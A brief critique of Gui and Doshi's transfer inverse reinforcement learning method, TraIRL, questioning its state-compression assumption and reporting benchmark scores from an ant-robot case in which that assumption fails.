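Gui and Doshi's guarantee assumes that experts in the source and target environments visit similar compressed states. Checking this requires an expert in the target environment, which the method is meant to do without. They trained such experts for evaluation, and report that compression reduced the Wasserstein distance between source and target from 2.1–3.0 to 0.55–0.81. But distances in different spaces are hard to compare. For example, an encoder that mapped every state to the same point would reduce the distance to zero but lose all information about the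 states.

Gui and Doshi also tested a case where the assumption fails. The ant's leg 0 was disabled in both source environments, but it was the only working leg in the target environment. TraIRL scored 152 and the three rival methods scored between 131 and 169, while an expert scored 1,655. The source demonstrations did not show how to use that leg. After Gui and Doshi added a single demonstration from the target environment and trained a new encoder for it, TraIRL's score rose to 1,397.
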